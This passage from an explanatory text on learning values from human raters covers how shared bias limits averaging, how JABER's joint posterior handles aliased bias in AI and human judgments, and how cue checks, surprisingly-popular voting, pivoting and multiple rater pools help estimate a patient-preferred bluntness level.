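Averaging can still help despite these problems. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its combined estimate has a lower expected squared error than the estimate of a member picked at random, and they find that crowds usually meet this standard despite bias and correlation. In the briefing example, the average of many raters is off by 0.05, while a single rater is typically off by about 0.07. But a crowd can meet this standard and still be badly wrong. They also find that it helps most to add a person whose errors differ as much as possible from everyone else's. Giving all raters the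 same briefing tends to remove such differences.

### Facts, reasons and verdicts

What raters tell one another matters as much as whether they communicate at all. A rater might share a fact ("in these interviews, most patients wanted the prognosis first"), a reason ("the word 'terminal' doesn't appear until the last line of the softer reply") or a verdict ("the softer one is better"). A guideline can contain all three. "Judge what the patient would want, not what you would want" specifies which θ to report, so it removes confusion without suggesting an answer. But "When in doubt, prefer the gentler reply" is a verdict, and it will shift the answers of all raters who follow it in the same direction.

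The case for sharing facts is the strongest, provided that the aim is informed judgement or knowledge about a population. Facts can settle questions that verdicts leave open, as with the dice, and raters who know where a fact came from can count it once. But raters who share facts may all depend on the same source, and by Dietrich and List's result, a majority can't be more reliable than the evidence its members share. Dividing the evidence among raters helps. Suppose that patients' preferences have a standard deviation of 0.2. If 25 raters all read the same ten interviews, their combined information about the average patient has a standard error of about 0.063. If each reads ten different interviews and the developer combines the answers, the standard error falls to about 0.013. If the aim is to measure a rater's present preference, even accurate facts are a problem, since they may change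 the θ the developer set out to measure.

Sharing reasons could correct errors that repetition can't, such as a persistent error caused by a misunderstood medical term. The theory supports this only indirectly, by showing the advantage of exchanging evidence over conclusions. The experiments above don't test it, since their participants exchanged guesses and numbers without explanations. Reasons also reveal raters' verdicts, and raters may count an argument five times because five colleagues repeated it. A cautious procedure would collect private answers first, then circulate each distinct reason once, without names or vote counts, and ask again. The developer should keep both sets of answers. If raters change their minds after learning what a word means, the second answer is probably better, but a change after a purely emotional appeal is harder to interpret.

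The evidence gives little support for showing raters one another's verdicts before they answer. People who see others' estimates tend to become more accurate individually, but the developer collects everyone's answers and can average them anyway. Sharing verdicts first mainly destroys information about how much raters would have disagreed. The same applies to showing raters AI suggestions, unless each item gets only one rater or the AI is far more accurate than the group.

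When several raters contribute to one adaptive search, later raters may be able to infer earlier verdicts even if they never communicate, because the pairs they see depend on earlier answers. A rater who joins late and sees only replies with bluntness close to 0.5 could guess that others have settled there, or come to regard anything outside that region as extreme. Mixing in pairs from the rest of the scale would hide the current estimate, but some questions would be less informative.

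## Detecting shared bias and deciding when to stop

Suppose a search settles at 0.50. Then θ could be 0.50 with no shared bias, or it could be 0.40 with a shared bias of 0.10 that moves every rater towards the blunt end, as in the biased search in "Allowing for errors that raters share". Under the logistic model, the chance of choosing the blunter reply depends only on θ + b − m, where b is the shared bias and m is the midpoint, so both explanations predict the same answers at every midpoint. A thousand more answers would make the estimate of θ + b more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it is bias.

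Prior beliefs about b therefore limit how much the developer can learn about θ from the answers. If shared biases are typically 0.05 in either direction, and the developer starts with no idea where θ is, the standard error of θ can never fall below 0.05.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. So a rater who always picks the softer reply may want softness, or may want bluntness and choose badly every time. Preferring the simpler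 explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which behaviour alone can't supply.

These assumptions can be modest. Most people would accept that the order in which a screen displays two replies doesn't affect which is better, and this is enough to classify an order effect as a bias. *Human irrationality* adds that people's mistakes can help an algorithm learn what they want, if it models the mistakes correctly.

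### Keeping both explanations

A developer who can't separate the two explanations can at least keep track of both. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) does this for quality control, where a system must decide whether to trust a rater's or an AI judge's choice between two replies. The system can ask another judge whether the choice looks right (a recheck), get a fresh choice, send the case to an arbitrator, accept the choice or leave the case unresolved. It stores a joint posterior, with one probability for each combination of a correct or wrong choice and an active or inactive bias.

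The log-odds that a new judgment supports the existing choice are w if the choice is correct and −w if it is wrong. An active bias towards the choice adds d to these log-odds. The table uses values from one of the paper's examples, with w = 1 and d = 2 for rechecks, and w = 1.2 and d = 0.8 for fresh choices.

| Existing choice | Bias towards it | Chance that a recheck supports it | Chance that a fresh choice matches it |
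|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | inactive | 73% | 77% |
| Correct | active | 95% | 88% |
| Wrong | inactive | 27% | 23% |
| Wrong | active | 73% | 40% |

Whenever d is twice w, rechecks support a wrong choice with an active bias exactly as often as they support a correct choice with no bias. Yang and colleagues call this aliasing.

Suppose the choice is wrong and the bias is active. Yang and colleagues prove that if d is greater than w, a method that treats rechecks as independent will assign a probability approaching 100% to the wrong choice being correct. For example, if the method starts at 60% and 15 of 20 rechecks support the choice, it reaches odds of about 33,000 to 1. JABER, starting from the same 60% and a 25% probability of bias, reaches 82% and stays there however many rechecks follow. It avoids false certainty but still rates the wrong choice as more likely to be correct, because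 rechecks can't change the relative probability of the two aliased explanations.

Approximate aliasing is almost as bad as exact aliasing. If d were 2.1 instead of 2, the two explanations would predict slightly different answers, but reaching odds of 100 to 1 between them would take nearly 5,000 rechecks. As d gets closer to exact aliasing, the information in each recheck falls in proportion to the square of the remaining distance.

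A fresh choice helps if bias affects it more or less, relative to its accuracy, than it affects a recheck, because the two explanations then predict different answers. In the table, a fresh choice matches the existing one 77% of the time under the unbiased explanation and 40% under the biased one, so a mismatch multiplies the odds of the biased explanation over the unbiased one by 2.6. One mismatch would cut JABER's odds for the existing choice from 4.5 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, and a second would turn the odds against that choice. But if d were 2.4 for fresh choices, they would be aliased too.

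Choosing the next step requires the joint probabilities of correctness and bias, not just the separate probability of each. Suppose both are 50% likely. If almost all the probability is on "correct without bias" and "wrong with bias", a recheck is nearly useless, and the best first step in the paper's example is a fresh choice. If almost all of it is on "correct with bias" and "wrong without bias", rechecks easily tell the two cases apart and cost less.

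### How well JABER works

Yang and colleagues measure loss as the cost of all judgments plus the penalties for wrong and unresolved cases. On average, JABER's expected loss was 4.65% lower than that of a method with separate probabilities for correctness and bias, and 10.05% lower than that of a method that looks only one step ahead. Both figures come from synthetic tests in which the answers follow JABER's own model, and both assume that a wrong final answer adds 80 times as much to the loss as a recheck. When a wrong answer added 20 times as much, the advantage over looking one step ahead was 3.40%. The 4.65% is an average over 25 settings with a single type of bias, where the reduction ranged from 0.6% to 13.2%.

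JABER also needs values for w and d for each kind of judgment, and the initial probabilities of error and bias. It assumes that a bias stays active or inactive throughout a case. Moderate mistakes in these values did little harm. When Yang and colleagues changed the sensitivities to bias by 20% or the initial probabilities of bias by 40%, the median increase in loss was 0.17% and the largest was 4.19%.

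They also tested JABER with AI judges on 40 factual claims. The judges who did the rechecks and fresh labels were deliberately given the same background text, which was sometimes misleading. Neither JABER nor the two methods above made any errors. JABER's loss was 2.67% lower than with separate probabilities and 16.99% lower than with one-step planning. A sequence of steps fixed in advance, using the same joint posterior, did exactly as well as JABER. When the penalties for wrong and unresolved cases were lower, JABER's loss was 19.33% higher than with separate probabilities.

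A fresh label is of limited use if it depends on the same source as the old one. For example, one claim concerned the publication date of *The Hobbit*. The background text gave the wrong day, and both a recheck and a fresh label repeated the error. JABER then assigned a 75.6% probability to the wrong answer, but still sent the case to the arbitrator, an AI model that had not seen the text. The arbitrator found the correct date.

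The best evidence that aliasing occurs in practice comes from recorded AI judgments on LLMBar, a benchmark that tests AI judges against human preferences. On its adversarial questions, later judgments supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when that choice was correct and 68.5% when it was wrong. Rechecking therefore gave almost no information about whether the first choice was correct, regardless of the method used to interpret the results.

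### Checks that change one thing

To separate bias from value, a developer has to change something that should affect only one of them. The table lists five checks that do this, roughly in order of cost.

| Check | Biases it can reveal | Biases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ only in one cue | A liking for that cue, such as length | Likings for cues that nobody suspected |
| Reversed order | A habit of choosing the reply in one position | Anything that moves with the reply, including its length |
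| Reworded question | Effects of wording, misread instructions, opinions made up on the spot | Biases that appear under every wording |
| Separate rater pools | Effects of one pool's recruitment, briefing or working conditions | Biases that all the pools share |
| Reference questions | Any bias that affects those questions, even if every rater shares it | Biases that appear only on questions without known answers |

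To test whether raters favour longer replies, the developer can write two replies with the same facts and the same bluntness, one much longer than the other. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the longer one, the extra length adds about 0.85 to the log-odds of a reply being chosen. In a query with slope 10 where the softer reply is longer by the same amount, this moves the apparent θ about 0.085 towards the soft end, with a standard error of about 0.02. The developer can subtract this shift, or make the softer reply longer in half of the queries and the blunter reply longer in the other half, so that the effect largely cancels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends length-controlled evaluation for this bias, and fact-checking or expert labels where raters prefer fluent but wrong answers. The test assumes that patients don't benefit from the extra length. If they do, the preference for longer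 replies is part of the value the developer is trying to learn.

Reversing the order requires no new replies. Suppose 73% of raters choose the softer reply when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second, so the log-odds are 1 and 0. The average, 0.5, measures the preference for the softer reply, and half the difference, also 0.5, measures the pull of the first position. With slope 10, that pull equals 0.05 on the scale. If the developer randomises the order in every query, the pull no longer shifts the estimate in either direction.

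A reworded question has to keep the same target, so it can't switch from what the rater wants to what most patients want. "Which reply is better for this patient?" and "Which reply is worse for this patient?" should produce opposite choices. If 60% of raters choose the softer reply as better and 55% choose it as worse, at least 15% must have chosen it both times. Those raters may have misread one of the questions or have no settled view.

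These inconsistencies don't necessarily cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was biased in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. However, part of this change could be because the remaining raters have different values. A developer who finds such a difference should examine it before discarding any raters.

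Rewording a question can also improve an estimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which averaging repeated estimates from one person helped less than averaging estimates from different people. Averaging repeated estimates from one person helped more when researchers asked that person to reconsider from a different premise. For the bluntness scale, a developer might ask raters to imagine that the patient has already guessed the diagnosis, but only if this doesn't change the situation they are judging.

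Suppose two pools of 50 raters give average values of 0.42 and 0.57. If individual estimates within each pool have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain it. More likely, at least one pool is biased or their raters hold different values. Pools that use the same guidelines are only partly separate.

Reference questions have known answers, so they can reveal a bias that every rater shares even if nobody suspected its cause. They are scarce for values because no instrument measures a value independently of people's judgments, and experts who write an answer key may have biases of their own. The best substitutes depend on the target:

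- For a population's centre, the developer can use a large random survey of patients on a few topics.
- For informed judgement, a small group can answer again after reading the evidence and talking to patients.
- For one person's own preference, there may be nothing better than what that person chooses later, with more experience.

Suppose the median for test results is 0.40 in a survey and 0.48 in the raters' answers. The 0.08 difference is evidence about the raters' bias on test results, but it applies to a cancer diagnosis only if the raters have the same bias there. Even without known answers, a developer can detect drift in a pool's standards by asking the same questions every month.

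### Asking raters what others will say

Some corrections use raters' own knowledge of what they have in common. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their answer and for the percentage of others they expect to give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority, so "no" gets more votes than predicted.

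To see why this works, suppose that raters judge which of two replies most patients would prefer. If most patients prefer the softer reply, 90% of raters will vote for it. If most prefer the blunter one, 60% of raters will still vote for the softer one, because everyone has heard that patients dislike harshness. Raters know these percentages and consider both cases equally likely at first, then update on their own opinion. A rater who votes for the softer reply predicts that 78% of raters will vote for it, and one who votes for the blunter reply predicts that 66% will vote for the softer one.

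| Correct reply | Actual votes for the softer reply | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softer | 90% | 76.8% | softer |
| Blunter | 60% | 73.2% | blunter |

In both cases, the majority chooses the softer reply, while the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer. Predictions are a mixture of the two possible vote shares, so the correct answer always gets a larger share of the vote than the average prediction. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no method can always identify the correct answer from votes and confidence alone, since two questions with different correct answers can produce the same votes and confidence levels.

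Across 490 questions on topics such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the rule had little room to differ from majority voting. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings. It asks people to predict only others' top choice or ranking, because a full prediction would need a percentage for every possible ranking.

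The guarantee assumes that raters have the same background beliefs (a shared prior), understand how votes depend on the truth, and answer honestly. Peer prediction, a related group of methods, rewards people according to how well their answers help predict other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) calls a shared prior unrealistic and proves that large and diverse groups can preserve the incentive for honesty without it. Honest raters can still share a bias. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the surprisingly popular answer may be wrong if the available evidence is misleading.

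The rule also makes sense only for questions of fact, including facts about what a population wants. Suppose 60% of patients say they prefer the softer reply, but they predict that 75% will say so. The rule would select the blunter reply because the patients overestimated how many others share their taste, even though most patients prefer the softer one.

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes a method for numerical estimates called pivoting. Each rater gives an estimate and predicts the average of the others' estimates. In the simplest version, the combined estimate is 2f − g, where f is the average estimate and g is the average prediction.

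In the common-signal model from "Deciding what raters may know and tell one another", θ is 0.40, the briefing points to 0.50, and raters give equal weight to the briefing and their private signals. The average estimate f is therefore 0.45. A rater whose estimate is x expects other raters' private signals to average x, so predicts that their estimates will average halfway between x and 0.50. This makes the average prediction g 0.475. Because g is closer to the briefing than f is, moving f away from g removes some of the briefing's influence. The adjusted estimate, 2f − g, is 0.425.

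Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction and reports 3f − 2g, which gives exactly 0.40 here. The result is exact because private signals have a weight of one half. With a weight of one quarter, f would be 0.475 and 3f − 2g would be about 0.44. Rilling proves that, in large groups that fit the model, 3f − 2g is the largest such correction whose expected squared error never exceeds that of the plain average, whatever the weights and however many raters have private information.

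In data from twelve experiments, Rilling's version had a lower error than the plain average every time, and in eight of the experiments it had the lowest error of the seven methods compared. The gain was often modest. For estimates of the calories in pictured food, the typical error fell from 419 to 382. In nine of the twelve, a larger correction would have worked better. In experiments where people estimated how often a biased coin lands heads, Palley and Soll found that the simpler version helped most when the true probability was close to 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%.

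Pivoting recovers the average private signal, so it can't remove a bias in those signals. If they average 0.37 when θ is 0.40, 3f − 2g gives 0.37. Pivoting would also fail to remove a preference for long replies that raters mistake for their own good judgement. It also requires numerical answers, while comparison queries produce choices. To get numbers, a developer could ask raters to estimate what share of patients would choose the softer reply, and to predict the other raters' average estimate.

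### Dividing raters among pools

If raters in the same pool share a bias, it matters how many pools the developer uses. Suppose that pool averages vary around θ with a standard deviation τ = 0.1, and that individual estimates vary around their pool's average with a standard deviation σ = 0.3. With P pools and N raters in total, the standard error of the overall average is

√(τ²/P + σ²/N).

The table shows different ways of dividing 100 raters into pools. The last column adds a bias with a typical size of 0.05 that all the pools share.

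| Pools | Raters in each | Standard error | Typical error with the common bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.104 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.044 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.037 | 0.062 |

Ten pools of ten raters give an estimate more than twice as precise as one pool of 100. A developer with a single pool would not see the problem, because the spread between its raters implies a standard error of 0.3/√100 = 0.03, less than a third of the true value. Two pools can reveal a large difference between them but give only a very rough estimate of τ. Adding more pools does not reduce the common bias.

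If each pool also costs S dollars to set up and each rater costs c dollars, the best number of raters per pool is (σ/τ)√(S/c). With $500 per pool and $20 per rater, that is 15. A budget of $8,000 then pays for ten pools of 15 raters, with a standard error of 0.04. The same money would pay for 375 raters in one pool, with a standard error of 0.101.

The calculation assumes that the pools' biases are independent, so the pools should differ in ways that could plausibly affect their biases. Ten groups from the same contractor with the same briefing may behave like one pool. The developer can recruit some pools through patient groups and others through an annotation company, and have different people write the briefings. If the pools also represent different populations, part of τ reflects real differences in values, and the developer should weight each pool by the size of the population it represents.

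### When to stop

JABER stops when ending the case now has a lower expected loss than any further step. To use this rule for a value on a scale, a developer needs to specify how bad errors of different sizes are. A simpler rule compares two standard deviations: s, the posterior's standard deviation if raters share no bias, and B, the typical size of the shared bias that remains plausible after the checks. The total uncertainty is about √(s² + B²).

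Suppose B is 0.05 and raters have a slope of 10, so that n answers near the indifference point give s = 1/√(25n).

| Answers | s | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 256 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.050 |

Going from 64 answers to 256 reduces the total by only about 8%. If the developer instead halves B after 64 answers, perhaps by balancing the lengths of the replies, the total falls to 0.035, lower than any number of further answers of the same kind could bring it.

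Once s is smaller than B, the developer should stop asking the same kind of question to the same kind of rater. They should then make whichever change would reduce B most for the money, such as using a new pool of raters, different wording, or pairs without the suspected cue. If no affordable change would help, or if none could alter the decision, they should stop collecting comparisons and report both uncertainties, for example as "0.50, with a standard error of 0.025 from rater noise and a possible shared bias of about 0.05 in either direction."

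The weak point is B. Differences between pools and the results of the cue tests give some idea of its size, but the size of any shared bias that no check has isolated is mostly a matter of judgement. Setting it to zero is also a judgement, and usually a worse one. Too much pessimism can increase the loss too. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on health questions, calibration put the accuracy of fresh labels at 72.7%, and JABER left every case unresolved. The labels were actually 80% accurate, and simply using them would have given a lower loss when they were cheap.

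For the hospital that offers only three styles, the choice changes at 0.35 and 0.65. With an estimate of 0.50, s = 0.025 and B = 0.05, a 95% interval that includes both rater noise and shared bias runs from 0.39 to 0.61, so the hospital can choose the middle style and stop. If the estimate is 0.60, the interval for rater noise alone runs from 0.551 to 0.649, just inside the range for the middle style, but the full interval extends to 0.71. Even with unlimited answers from the same raters, the upper end would stay near 0.70. The hospital needs a new pool of raters or a different kind of question before it can rule out the bluntest style.
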